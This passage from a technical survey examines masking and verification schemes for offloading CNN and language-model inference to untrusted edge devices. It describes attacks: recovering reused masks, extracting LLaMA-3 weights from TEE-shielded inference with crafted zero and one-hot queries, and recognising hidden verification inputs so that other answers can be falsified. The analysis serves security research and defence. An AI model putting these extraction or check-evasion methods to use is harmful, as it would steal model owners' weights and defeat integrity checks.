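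The owner's laptop therefore runs all of AlexNet's linear layers once for every image that the edge device will later process. If the camera can connect to the laptop, it could send its pictures there instead. This would transfer much less data, since an AlexNet input takes up about 155 KB at one byte per number and its masks take up well over a hundred times as much. Remote refilling makes sense mainly if the laptop is off or far away when the camera takes a picture, because masks can be sent in advance but an alarm has to be raised promptly.

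Refilling also doubles the traffic, since masking one AlexNet image already involves exchanging 20.49 MB with the edge device. For 720 images a day, the new masks total 14.4 GB, which takes about 25 minutes to transfer at 10 MB per second, the speed of the WiFi network that Tian and colleagues used. The owner has to encrypt all of it, and the scheme is then no more secure than the encryption on the refill link.

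### Storing less for each image

Slalom stores only the unmasking terms, because its TEE can regenerate the masks from their seed when an image arrives. For AlexNet, this would reduce the numbers stored per image from 1,074,307 to 659,272, and a 32 GB card would hold enough for about 2,600 images instead of 1,600.

The number format makes a bigger difference. With four bytes per number instead of LEP-CNN's 20, the unmasking terms for one image take up 2.6 MB, and the card would last for about 13,000 images, or 18 days for the security camera. A seed can't also replace the unmasking terms, because the device would have to run the layer to recompute them.

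In Tramèr and Boneh's design, the TEE encrypts the unmasking terms and stores them in the host computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, neither of which has to be trusted, rather than in its own small protected memory. The storage has to be fast because the TEE must load each layer's terms in time to unmask the answer.

An IoT device could do something similar, although neither paper suggests it. The owner could put encrypted unmasking terms in the cloud storage that already holds the model, and the edge device could fetch them and send them to the camera with each answer. The camera would store only a seed and a key. It would receive 659,272 extra numbers per image, which would add 61% to the traffic, and the owner would still have to compute new terms for every image. But the memory card would no longer limit the number of images, and the camera would never have to reuse a mask.

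### A fixed pool of 8,192 numbers

The 2022 scheme keeps storage constant by making new masks out of old random numbers. It works as follows:

1. The owner loads a pool of 8,192 secret random numbers onto the device, together with a table of these numbers multiplied by the CNN's weights.
2. For each number xⱼ in a layer's input, the device picks T entries from the pool at random. Their sum is the mask rⱼ.
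3. The device sends xⱼ + rⱼ, and the edge device returns Σ wⱼ(xⱼ + rⱼ), as in LEP-CNN.
4. The device looks up the products that make up Σ wⱼrⱼ in the table and subtracts them.

The designers recommend that T be at least 10, or at least 6 for a lower level of security. They report that the stored data takes 0.54 GB for a small CNN called SqueezeNet and 2.61 GB for ResNet-50, however many images the device processes. AlexNet's fully-connected layers have too many weights, so they offload only its convolutional layers, for which the stored data takes 1.98 GB.

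With T = 6, there are about 8,192⁶/720 ≈ 2⁶⁸ possible selections (the 720 is there because order doesn't matter). An operator who records everything can compare every mask with every other, and N masks form about N²/2 pairs. Some repeat therefore becomes likely once N reaches roughly 2³⁴, or 17 billion, even though the device is unlikely to make any particular selection twice. AlexNet's convolutional layers have 397,627 inputs per image, so reaching that number takes around 50,000 images, or about ten weeks for the security camera. With T = 10, a repeat would take around 50 billion images.

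If the masks are about as long as LEP-CNN's 160 bits, the operator can spot a repeat by sorting the masked values and looking for two that are nearly equal. Unrelated 160-bit numbers almost never fall within a few hundred of each other. A single repeat does little harm because it reveals only the difference between two inputs, perhaps from pictures taken weeks apart. But the number of repeats grows with the square of the number of images, and much faster when T is small. The designers suggest a smaller T for users who only want to stop an attacker from recovering the pool. But with T = 2 there are only 34 million possible sums, and a single image would contain about 2,400 pairs of inputs with the same mask.

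### What the proofs leave out

The designers prove two results about attackers who can choose the pictures themselves, and who therefore learn the masks exactly.

One proof is meant to show that the attacker can't recover the pool. Each mask gives the attacker an equation such as k₁₇ + k₄₀₂ + … = r, but the attacker doesn't know which pool entries are in it. The proof assumes that the attacker has to guess the right entries for at least 8,192 equations, and shows that the chance of doing so is negligible. This rules out guessing, but not a method that works out which entries were used and their values at the same time.

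The other result is that the attacker can't tell which of two pictures the device has masked. The proof replaces the masks with truly random numbers one at a time, on the grounds that nobody could notice any single replacement. That is reasonable for a mask considered alone, but an attacker who has seen thousands of other masks from the same pool has more information, and the proof doesn't account for it.

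With 160-bit entries, the pool contains 8,192 × 160 ≈ 1.3 million random bits. Each new mask adds only the 68 bits used to choose six entries, while a truly random mask would need 160 new bits. After about 14,300 masks, the device has used fewer random bits than a one-time pad of that length requires, and the first layer of AlexNet alone has 154,587 inputs. The masks therefore can't all be independent and uniform, so secrecy depends on the assumption that nobody can find the pattern efficiently.

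### The hidden subset sum problem

Cryptographers have studied this kind of pattern since the 1990s. In 1998 Boyko, Peinado and Venkatesan proposed a very similar method for speeding up digital signatures. Signing requires a random number x and the power gˣ modulo a prime, which is slow to compute. Their generator stores a set of random numbers with their powers. To get a new pair, it adds some of the stored numbers and multiplies the corresponding powers. They suggested storing 512 numbers and using 64 at a time.

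To break the generator, an attacker has to solve the hidden subset sum problem. The attacker is given many sums modulo M, each over a subset of n unknown numbers α₁ to αₙ, and must find both the numbers and the subsets. Nguyen and Stern found a way to do this without guessing the subsets in *The Hardness of the Hidden Subset Sum Problem and Its Cryptographic Implications* (1999).

Suppose the attacker has sums h₁, h₂ and so on, and finds small whole numbers u₁, u₂, … such that

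u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … = 0 modulo M.

Each hᵢ is a sum of some of the αs, so the left side is also a combination of α₁ to αₙ. The multiplier of each α is the total of the uᵢ for the sums that include it, which is also small. If M is large enough, random αs almost certainly satisfy no relation with multipliers this small unless all the multipliers are zero. The attacker therefore learns from each list of u values that certain totals are zero, which restricts the possible selections. With enough lists, the attacker can recover the selections and then solve ordinary equations for the αs. The attacker can find the lists using lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that search for short vectors in a regular grid of points.

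Nguyen and Stern solved the problem for up to 90 hidden numbers. Coron and Gini, in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem* (2020), reached 170 with the same method and newer software, but found that its running time grows exponentially. Their own algorithm takes time proportional to about n⁹, where n is the number of hidden numbers, and handled n = 250 in a few hours on one PC. Their analysis of its running time was partly heuristic, but in *Provably Solving the Hidden Subset Sum Problem via Statistical Learning* (2021) they gave an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time.

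None of this comes close to breaking a pool of 8,192. The 2020 algorithm needs about n²/2 sums, or 34 million, which the security camera would send in 84 images. But 8,192 is 33 times 250, so the running time would be about 40 trillion times as long as for n = 250. The masks' 160-bit modulus is also far too small. Coron and Gini's experiments used about 0.07n² + n log₂ n bits, which is 4.8 million for this pool. Nguyen and Stern give a slightly easier condition for sums that use only a few of the hidden numbers, but the 2022 scheme doesn't meet that either. And an operator who doesn't know the pictures has only masked values to work with.

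That doesn't make the scheme secure. Researchers designed these algorithms for other parameters, and sums of only six entries have a lot of structure that a specialised attack might use.

Nguyen and Stern also prove that if there are many more possible selections than possible sums, the sums are very close to uniformly random. For most pools this is true even for someone who knows the pool, so reusing it does no harm. The 2022 scheme is far from meeting this condition, since its 2⁶⁸ selections can produce only a tiny fraction of all 160-bit numbers. With Slalom's 24-bit modulus and T = 10, however, there would be about 2⁸⁴ selections for every possible sum. Masks would often repeat, as one-time masks of that size also do, but the operator could not tell when.

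This safer version requires too much computation and storage. If the device chooses pool entries separately for every input, correcting one output of AlexNet's fourth convolution takes 10 lookups for each of 3,456 inputs, or 34,560 additions. Computing the output directly takes 6,912 operations. Even T = 6 would be slower than running the layer on the device. A table with one product for each pair of weight and pool entry would contain at least 19 billion products for AlexNet's convolutional layers, which can't fit into 1.98 GB.

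The designers nevertheless measured a large speedup, so their program probably used the same selection for many inputs at once. The device could then store the effect of a whole selection and unmask with little computation. Reuse would also mean far fewer random choices per image than the proofs assume.

### Masks made from ten stored vectors

Systems that protect language models with a TEE often share selections in exactly this way. They store a few complete masks, each as long as the layer's input, along with the corresponding unmasking terms. For each new input, the TEE draws random coefficients α₁ to α_K and uses the mask

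m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K,

where n₁ to n_K are the stored masks. The layer is linear, so the unmasking term is the same combination of the stored terms.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu explain why combining stored masks fails. All combinations of two arrows in a room lie in one plane, so someone who knows the plane can still see movement at right angles to it. In the same way, all combinations of ten stored masks lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. Their example is a layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B. Its input has 14,336 dimensions, and the masks can hide at most ten of them.

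Saini and colleagues consider a company that installs its model on a customer's computer and wants to keep the weights secret. The company shuffles the weights, and only the TEE knows the order. The customer controls everything outside the TEE and can give it any input. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker submits an input of zeros slightly more than K times. The TEE returns bare masks, from which the attacker calculates the subspace and a filter that removes it.
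2. The attacker submits inputs with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, one for each position. After filtering, each result shows where the TEE moved the 1.

With K = 10, this took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. A layer of the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 took 53,258 queries and about 101 minutes. An attacker who repeats this for every layer gets a complete copy of the model. The copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

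The same weakness defeats some checks on the graphics processor's answers. In Soter and TSQP, the TEE hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, and makes each test input by combining ten stored ones. An attacker who finds the subspace spanned by the stored inputs can recognize the tests, answer them correctly, and falsify everything else.

Using a random subset of the stored masks each time doesn't stop the attack, because the results still lie in the same subspace and the attacker only needs more samples. Storing more masks slows the attack proportionally, but a TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 per layer for LLaMA-3 8B. The attacker doesn't need to know K, because the number of independent directions among the samples stops growing when it reaches K.

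Designers accept this risk for speed. If the TEE draws a fresh mask each time, it has to compute the unmasking term itself, which takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer and requires a weight matrix of about 224 MB. With ten stored masks, it takes 0.23 milliseconds and requires 0.7 MB. In tests on an Intel SGX processor, fresh masks made the system 37 to 55 times slower. A user with a 128-token prompt would wait 187 seconds for the first token instead of 3.6.

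This comparison leaves out Slalom's approach of preparing fresh masks in advance and storing their unmasking terms on an ordinary disk. For this one type of layer in LLaMA-3 8B, storing those terms would take about half a megabyte per token at four bytes per number. A disk could hold enough for many conversations, but someone would have to keep preparing new masks.

The attacks ran on simulations of the protocols, and they target model weights and answer checks, not private pictures. The operator of an edge device already has the weights in most IoT schemes, and can't feed the camera an exact list of zeros and ones. Still, hiding weights and hiding pictures depend on the same property of the masks. If a camera built its masks from ten stored vectors, an operator who found the subspace they span could recover almost all of each picture. Some nearly black pictures taken at night would be enough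 to find that subspace approximately.

### Stored matrices and repeated pixels

Lu and colleagues also combine whole stored masks in their scheme for private images. Before inference begins, the client generates λ₂ random matrices R₁, R₂, … and computes an unmasking term Pₗ = W × Rₗ for each, where W is the weight matrix. For each input, the client adds a random subset of the matrices to the input and later subtracts the matching Pₗ terms from the answer.

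The pool stays the same for every image. Lu and colleagues generate it once, then list the steps the client performs for each input, starting with choosing a subset. Generating a new pool for each image would also be pointless, because the client would have to run the layer λ₂ times to prepare it.

Their privacy proof counts only guesses, so it doesn't rule out an attack that compares messages. The attack described here is derived from their equations. It doesn't appear in their paper and hasn't been tested on their program.

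The server starts from how the client prepares the image. LEP-CNN masks the image directly, whereas Lu and colleagues first unroll it, copying the patch under each kernel position into a separate column. Neighbouring patches overlap, so most pixels appear several times. In the 3 by 3 example with a 2 by 2 kernel, the middle pixel (value 4) belongs to all four patches. With a 3 by 3 kernel, most pixels appear nine times.

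The client adds a different mask entry to each copy of a pixel. Suppose it adds 17 to one copy of the middle pixel and 52 to another, so that the server receives 21 and 56. The server doesn't know the pixel's value, but it knows that both copies have the same value. Subtracting 21 from 56 gives 35, which is the difference between the two mask entries and doesn't depend on the picture. For the first layer of AlexNet, unrolling turns 154,587 numbers into 1,098,075, so the server gets 943,488 independent differences of this kind from every image, which it can use to tell one mask from another.

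The fingerprint of a sum of matrices is the sum of their fingerprints. Every image's fingerprint is therefore a combination of the same λ₂ unknown ones, and any λ₂ + 1 such combinations must be linearly dependent. Ordinary linear algebra gives the server numbers c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, for which the weighted fingerprints add up to zero. The stored matrices are random and have far more entries than there are matrices, so their fingerprints are almost certainly independent of each other. The weighted sum can then only be zero if every stored matrix cancels out. Applying the same weights to the masked images removes the masks:

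Σ cₜ(Xₜ + Bₜ) = Σ cₜXₜ,

where Xₜ is the unrolled image number t and Bₜ is the sum of the matrices that the client added to it.

With two stored matrices, three images are enough:

| Image | Matrices the client adds | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | R₁ | X₁ + R₁ |
| X₂ | R₂ | X₂ + R₂ |
| X₃ | R₁ and R₂ | X₃ + R₁ + R₂ |

The server adds the first two messages and subtracts the third, which leaves X₁ + X₂ − X₃. If a fixed camera took all three pictures, the background is added twice and subtracted once, so the result shows the background overlaid with ghost images of anything that moved.

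A larger pool makes the result harder to read. With λ₂ = 100, the server gets its first combination from the 101st image, which arrives in less than three and a half hours at 720 images a day. That combination may mix a hundred pictures with very uneven weights, and rounding errors in the client's floating-point arithmetic could blur it further, so separating unrelated pictures from it would be difficult. But every further image adds another combination, and after 1,000 images the server has 900 equations for 1,000 unknown pictures. If it also knows a hundred of the pictures, for example because the lights were off, it can normally solve for the rest.

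Small pools fail sooner and more simply. A pool of ten matrices has 1,023 non-empty subsets, so after 38 images there is an even chance that the client has used the same subset twice. If it has, the two fingerprints are identical, and the server can subtract one masked image from the other.

Layers with 1 by 1 kernels don't repeat any pixels, so their inputs have no fingerprints. That wouldn't protect the photographs fed to the VGG and ResNet networks that Lu and colleagues tested, because both networks begin with larger kernels. The client could avoid the fingerprints by masking the picture before unrolling it. But the masks would still come from the same small subspace, and a server that knew enough of the pictures could find that subspace as Saini and colleagues do.

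Storage limits the size of the pool. For AlexNet's convolutional layers, each stored set of matrices and unmasking terms takes up about 20 MB at four bytes per number, so a 32 GB card can hold about 1,700 sets. If the masks were properly uniform and the client deleted each set after one use, 1,700 images would stay hidden. If the client instead combines random subsets of the stored sets, it can keep masking images indefinitely, but the server can start cancelling masks by image 1,701.

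## Checking that the edge device computed correctly

Masks don't ensure that the edge device's answers are correct. The IoT device subtracts the same unmasking term whatever it gets back, so if the operator adds 1,000 to a masked output, the unmasked output is also 1,000 too high. AlexNet's last layer returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. By adding a large number to the score for "dog", an operator can make a camera report a dog in every picture, even though the operator can't see the pictures.

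### Laziness, sabotage and faults

An operator may return wrong results to save work, as Tian and colleagues fear, or to sabotage a competitor's camera, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the first motive in cloud services, where a provider may secretly run a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises. An honest operator may also return wrong results because of a failing memory chip or an outdated copy of the model.

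These causes produce different patterns of errors. A lazy operator gets a large share of the numbers wrong. A saboteur can compute everything correctly and then change a few numbers. A flipped bit in memory may corrupt a single output, while an outdated model makes nearly all of them wrong.

Masking makes skipped work easier to detect, although Tian and colleagues don't mention this. An operator who skips an output doesn't know the unmasking term, so unmasking a made-up answer leaves a random number about as large as the masks. With LEP-CNN's 160-bit masks, that is far larger than any real output, which would have about 50 bits for 30-bit inputs and 8-bit weights. The device could therefore reject nearly every made-up answer by its size. Running a smaller model wouldn't help the operator, because its weights wouldn't match the unmasking terms. This test is weaker in Slalom, where real outputs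 may use much of the available range, and it can't detect small changes, such as adding 1,000 to the right answer.

### Recomputing a sample

LEP-CNN's optional check is simple. The IoT device picks some of a convolutional layer's outputs at random, recomputes them and compares. If the layer has N outputs, a share θ of them is wrong and the device samples a share q, then

Pr[detected] = 1 − C((1 − θ)N, qN) / C(N, qN),

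where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every sampled output happens to be a correct one.

AlexNet's first layer has 290,400 outputs, and Tian and colleagues sample 0.2% of them, or 581. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 0.99⁵⁸¹, or 0.3%, so the chance of detecting the cheating is about 99.7%. If only one output is wrong, the chance of detecting it is 581/290,400, or 0.2%.

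The 1% case represents an operator who skips 1% of the work, which saves far too little to justify those odds of being caught. An operator who makes up the whole layer fails on the first sample. The single wrong output represents sabotage or a memory error, and sampling is nearly useless against either. A saboteur could change about 346 outputs of the first layer and still have an even chance of going undetected.

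Repeated sabotage is more likely to be detected. If the operator changes one first-layer output in each of the security camera's 720 daily pictures, the camera has a 76% chance of detecting a change within a day. The operator would run less risk by waiting to sabotage one important picture. The masks hide which picture that is, but the time at which a request arrives may help the operator guess.

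For the five convolutional layers, Tian and colleagues sample 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.8%, 0.8% and 1.1% of the outputs, which comes to roughly 500 outputs per layer. The device needs about 459 samples to catch a 1% error rate with 99% probability, regardless of layer size, so the check takes up a smaller share of the work in larger layers.

Recomputing the sampled outputs for one AlexNet image takes 12.4 million operations, compared with 1.07 million for masking and unmasking. On the Raspberry Pi, this raised the total time from 3.508 to 4.166 seconds. The Pi also has to store the kernels, because it can't predict which outputs it will recompute. Tian and colleagues put this storage at 45 to 227 KB per layer, but their formula leaves out the depth of the kernels. At four bytes each, the roughly 3.7 million weights in the five layers take up 15 MB, which is still very little on a 32 GB card.

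More seriously, the check doesn't seem to cover the fully-connected layers. Tian and colleagues describe sampling "each layer", but their overhead tables include checking only for convolutions, and the times for the three fully-connected layers don't change when the check is on. The operator who adds a large number to the score for "dog" would therefore go unnoticed. Extending the check to these layers would mean storing another 58.6 million weights, and sampling a few of the 1,000 final scores would still usually miss the altered one.

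### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds found a way to test a matrix product without recomputing it. To check whether C = AB for n by n matrices, the verifier draws a random vector s, computes A(Bs), and compares it with Cs. This takes 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary method takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

Tramèr and Boneh adapt the idea to a single layer. Write the layer as y = Wx, and let s be a secret list of random numbers, one for each output, drawn from a set S. Before any pictures arrive, the trusted side computes one number for each input,

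s̃ⱼ = Σ sᵢwᵢⱼ, summed over all outputs i.

When an answer y comes back, it checks whether

Σ sᵢyᵢ = Σ s̃ⱼxⱼ.

A correct answer always passes, since both sides are then the same double sum of sᵢwᵢⱼxⱼ.

To see why a wrong answer almost always fails, let eᵢ be the error in output i. The answer passes only if Σ sᵢeᵢ = 0. At least one error, say eₖ, isn't zero, so the equation can be solved for sₖ:

sₖ = −(1/eₖ) × Σ sᵢeᵢ, summed over all i except k.

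With the other entries of s fixed, the right-hand side is a single number, and sₖ is equally likely to be any member of S. The chance that they match is therefore at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of members in S. Because the operator doesn't know s, they can't choose errors that raise the chance above this limit.

The small layer used earlier, which works modulo 97, shows the check in action. The edge device received nine masked numbers and returned 39, 94, 72 and 78. Let s be 5, 11, 3 and 8. The weighted sum of the answers is

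5 × 39 + 11 × 94 + 3 × 72 + 8 × 78 = 2,069,

which is 32 modulo 97. The precomputed numbers s̃ are 5, 21, 22, 3, 19, 27, 0, 3 and 8. Multiplying them by the nine masked inputs and adding gives 5,658, which is also 32 modulo 97. If the edge device changes the 72 to 73, the first sum becomes 35 and the check fails.

The proof divides by eₖ, so the modulus must be prime. Modulo 2³², an operator could add 2³¹ to one output, and the sum would stay the same whenever the matching entry of s was even, which happens half the time.

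Slalom draws the entries of s from the whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹ and runs the check twice with independent lists. A wrong layer then passes with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. A single check could not be that reliable with Slalom's modulus, because there are only about 2²⁴ different numbers to draw from. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of accepting a wrong result at less than one in 22 billion. This bound covers the whole network because the trusted side runs the activation and pooling layers itself.

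### What the check costs

Each check takes one multiplication per input and output, however many weights the layer has. For AlexNet, that is 1,074,307 multiplications and about as many additions. Running the check twice takes 4.3 million operations, roughly a third of what LEP-CNN uses for sampling. The two runs cover all eight layers and detect a single altered number almost every time. Based on operation counts, there is no good reason to use sampling instead on a device with exact whole-number arithmetic.

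Freivalds' check also needs much less storage than the masks. The device uses only s and s̃, not the weights, and the same s works for every layer. For VGG16, this reduced the memory that Slalom's TEE needed for the model from 550 MB to 36 MB. For AlexNet, two sets of s and s̃ would take about 5.6 MB.

These secrets can be reused, unlike masks. A mask is part of every message, so reusing it exposes it, but s never leaves the device. When an attempt to cheat fails, the operator learns only that one pattern of errors doesn't work. Tramèr and Boneh note that the operator's chance of ever cheating successfully grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. The security camera would check about 21 million AlexNet layers in ten years, so even an operator who falsified all of them would have less than a one in 50,000 chance of ever succeeding. The owner's laptop therefore needs to compute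 s̃ only once per model.

On VGG16, Slalom took about a fifth longer per image with masking and the check than with masking alone. With the check but no masks, it was 20.3 times as fast as the TEE alone. The speedup in that setting was only 3.6 times on MobileNet, whose layers do little arithmetic for each number they handle, so checking a layer's output instead of computing it saves less work.

Lu and colleagues use a slight variation of this idea. Their client draws a random number for each output channel and uses these numbers to blend all the kernels into one, which they call the verification vector. It applies this kernel to the masked input and compares the result, position by position, with the same blend of the server's answers. Their proof is the one given above, with a bound of 1/|Z|, where Z is the range of possible random entries.

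Their version requires more computation because the client draws new random numbers and blends the kernels again for every input. In AlexNet's fourth convolution, the blending would take about 1.3 million multiplications, and the comparison another 650,000. One of Slalom's precomputed checks takes 130,000. The proof doesn't require new random numbers for each input, so the client could keep the verification vector secret and reuse it. In their tests, verification took 838 ms of the 2,571 ms total for VGG-16 and 1,756 of 7,125 ms for ResNet-50. These verification times exclude the blending, which they count as part of masking.

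The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Lu and colleagues use floating-point numbers, so even a correct answer may give two slightly different sums because of rounding. The client has to tolerate small differences, so a saboteur can make changes small enough to pass. Large masks make this worse if the client checks the masked data, since the rounding errors grow with the masks.

Lu and colleagues' scheme tests the answer before unmasking it, while Slalom tests it afterwards and so also catches a damaged unmasking term. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, the client gets the kernels from the server, so its check can show that the server used those kernels but cannot detect whether the server supplied the wrong model at the start.

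When a check fails, the device can send the same masked input to another edge device or run the layer itself. A check cannot force an edge device to answer.

### Committing first and auditing later

VeriSplit offloads VGG16 without masks. The worker runs every layer and returns only the result. The worker could use a smaller model to produce a believable label, and the camera has no intermediate results to test.

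The worker therefore also sends a commitment, a short value that fixes all its intermediate results without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. The process goes as follows:

1. The worker hashes the input and each layer's output. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment.
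2. The camera stores the commitment, and the worker keeps the picture but deletes the intermediate results.
3. When the camera has time, it picks part of a layer to audit. The worker runs the model again and sends that part's inputs and outputs, together with the neighbouring hashes in the tree.
4. The camera rebuilds the commitment from these hashes to confirm that the worker hasn't changed its story. It then recomputes the outputs from the inputs.

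The commitment exposes a worker that uses a model that needs less computation for every picture and runs the real one only when audited, because the real model's results wouldn't match what the worker had committed to.

An honest worker could also fail the audit. A hash changes completely if a single digit of the hashed data changes, and floating-point sums can differ in the last digit when a processor adds the terms in another order. To pass, the worker therefore has to reproduce its own rounding exactly. Xia and colleagues mention efforts to remove such differences for a related method, in which several providers repeat the same computation.

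The chance of catching a cheat depends on how the camera samples. Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance of missing every error with LEP-CNN's formula, raised to the power k for k audited images. The formula assumes that the camera picks individual numbers at random, but VeriSplit divides each layer into contiguous blocks, each about 1% of the layer in their example. A worker that runs the wrong model corrupts every block, so one audit is enough to catch it. But if a worker changes only one block out of a hundred, auditing one block of that layer has only a 1% chance of catching it, even if every number in the changed block is wrong.

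Late detection lets the camera's owner drop a dishonest worker, rerun old pictures that still exist and correct any records based on them. Fear of losing business may also keep a manufacturer honest. But an audit the next morning is too late if a burglar alarm failed to sound overnight or a drone has already crashed. Late auditing therefore suits a camera that counts visitors much better than one that unlocks a door. The worker also has to keep the unmasked pictures until the camera has finished auditing them, which is a drawback for privacy.

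Zhang and colleagues timed VGG16 on a Raspberry Pi 4 with four cores. Running it on the Pi took 1,746 ms and offloading it took 491 ms, but auditing 1% of the intermediate values added 1,503 ms on average. Auditing every picture would therefore take longer than not offloading. If the camera audits one picture in ten, the average time per picture falls to about 640 ms. Some of the audit time is spent waiting for the worker and the network, and offloading with verification reduced the load on the Pi's processor from 2.61 to 0.63.

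When it uses masks, VeriSplit works layer by layer, so the camera has each layer's input and output. It can save them and recompute any of the results when it is idle. For a vision transformer on a one-core device with 1 GB of memory, recomputing all the offloaded results took 17 seconds, on top of 26 seconds for the inference. A version of Freivalds' check that allows for rounding would avoid most of this work.

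### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server convince a client that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights. Systems that produce these proofs represent the whole network, including the activations, as equations in a finite field. The server commits to the weights and intermediate results and then proves that they satisfy the equations.

Much of the work uses the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the server claims that the values of a polynomial h add up to H over all 2ᵐ ways of setting its m variables to zero or one. An entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The server first sends a polynomial q₁(z), which is the same sum with the first variable left open. The client checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H, picks a random number r₁, and asks the server to prove that the remaining sum equals q₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a million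 terms takes about 20 rounds. At the end, the client uses the commitments to check only a single value of h. A server with a false total must send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random r₁ almost certainly exposes it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that zkCNN, a proof system for CNNs, should prevent a server that has committed to a model from getting the client to accept a prediction that the model doesn't make. The client must still establish that the commitment is to the intended model.

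Early systems could handle only tiny networks. Tramèr and Boneh report that the largest one tested in SafetyNets, from 2017, had four layers and used squaring as its activation. *ZKTorch* (2025) supports 61 types of layer and can prove standard models such as ResNet-50. Speed remains the obstacle. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, split the proof into parts that a server can prepare at the same time, and compared this with zkCNN on a machine with 192 processor cores:

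| Network | zkCNN | zkComposer, five parts | Proof size with zkComposer | Memory with zkComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24.6 s | 9.8 s | 734 KB | 11.3 GB |
| VGG16 | 67.0 s | 20.6 s | 1,046 KB | 17.1 GB |

The client checked a proof in about a millisecond. Polyhedra, a proof software company, reports a much shorter proving time of 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16 on a single processor thread. These figures may be for different networks, since proof systems often use versions of VGG-16 for small images. The version in the original zkCNN work had 15 million weights, compared with 138.4 million in Slalom's.

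Even 2.2 seconds is longer than the Raspberry Pi 4 took to run VGG16 by itself. Xia and colleagues explain that proving a result takes much more work than computing it because the server has to use large field elements instead of the short numbers that AI chips handle well, and has to commit to every intermediate value.

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, as VeriSplit does, but opens a few of them immediately. For the language model Llama-2-7B, making the commitment took 5.8 ms and checking took 12.44 ms, while a full proof took 388.3 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such methods assume models that behave differently also have measurably different activations. They are a reasonable way to catch a swapped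 model, but offer much less protection against someone who runs the right model and changes one score.

Full proofs also solve a different problem from masking. In Sanjaya and colleagues' setting, the server sees the client's input and hides the weights. An edge device that receives masked data can't run the activations, so it can't prove the whole network. It could prove each linear layer separately, but when the owner already has the weights, Freivalds' check can verify those layers with a tiny fraction of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* (2024) combines proofs with homomorphic encryption to hide the input as well, and tests this on small-image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

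The costs in the table for Freivalds' check apply Slalom's method to AlexNet.

| Check | What it catches | Cost to the IoT device | Works with masks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in LEP-CNN | Widespread errors in convolutional layers; rarely a single altered output | 12.4 million operations per AlexNet image, plus the stored kernels | Yes |
| Freivalds' check in Slalom, run twice | Any error in any linear layer, except with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer | 4.3 million operations per AlexNet image, plus 5.6 MB of stored secrets | Yes, with a prime modulus |
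| Verification vector of Lu and colleagues | Any error in a convolutional layer that is larger than the rounding tolerance, almost always | 838 ms for VGG-16 on a laptop-class processor, plus the blending of the kernels | Yes |
| Merkle-tree audit in VeriSplit | A wrong model in any audited picture; small changes only by luck, and always late | 1,503 ms per audited VGG16 picture | Not as tested; the worker sees the picture |
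| Zero-knowledge proof | Any result that the committed model doesn't give, almost always | About 1 ms to check, after waiting 9.8 s for an AlexNet proof | Only for one linear layer at a time |

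## Using several edge devices that must not collude

Masking with a single edge device has two limits, even when the answers are checked. The edge device holds the model's weights, and the IoT device has to take the data back after every linear layer to run the activation itself. With a second edge device, the owner can split the weights so that neither machine has the real ones, or the two machines can run the activation layers together without seeing the values. Both methods require that the machines never pool what they receive. Papers call such machines "non-colluding".

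### Hiding the model with two workers

VeriSplit uses a second worker to hide the model. Zhang and colleagues first show why one worker isn't enough. Suppose the camera adds a random mask δ to the weights W and another, β, to the bias b, and gives the worker the sums. The worker returns

(W + δ)x + b + β,

and the camera has to subtract δx + β. Unlike the unmasking term for an input mask, δx depends on the picture, so the owner can't prepare it in advance. And δ has as many numbers as W, so computing δx takes as much work as running the layer.

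With two workers, δx cancels. The first holds (W + δ)/2 and (b + β)/2, and the second holds (W − δ)/2 and (b − β)/2. The camera sends both the same input and adds their answers:

½(W + δ)x + ½(b + β) + ½(W − δ)x + ½(b − β) = Wx + b.

The neuron in the earlier example has weights 1, 2, 1 and 1. Its inputs are 2, 0, 3 and 2, so its output is 7. If δ is 5, −8, 3 and 9, the first worker holds the weights 3, −3, 2 and 5 and returns 22. The second holds the weights −2, 5, −1 and −4 and returns −15. The two results add up to the original output, 7.

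The camera can keep the same δ for every picture, because each worker receives its weights only once. VeriSplit's floating-point masks leak a little information about the weights, as they do about pictures. At k = 10, a single worker could narrow down the values of about 5% of the weights, or about 3 million in a model the size of AlexNet.

Hiding the weights without masking the inputs has a more serious weakness, which the security analysis by Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover. Each worker receives the real input of every offloaded layer. In AlexNet, the input to convolution 5 is the output of convolution 4 after ReLU, so a worker would have the input to convolution 4 and every positive output. Each positive output gives a linear equation for the kernel that produced it, with 3,457 unknowns (the weights and the bias). One picture gives up to 169 equations per kernel. If a third of the outputs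 are positive, about 60 pictures could be enough to recover the layer without any data from the other worker.

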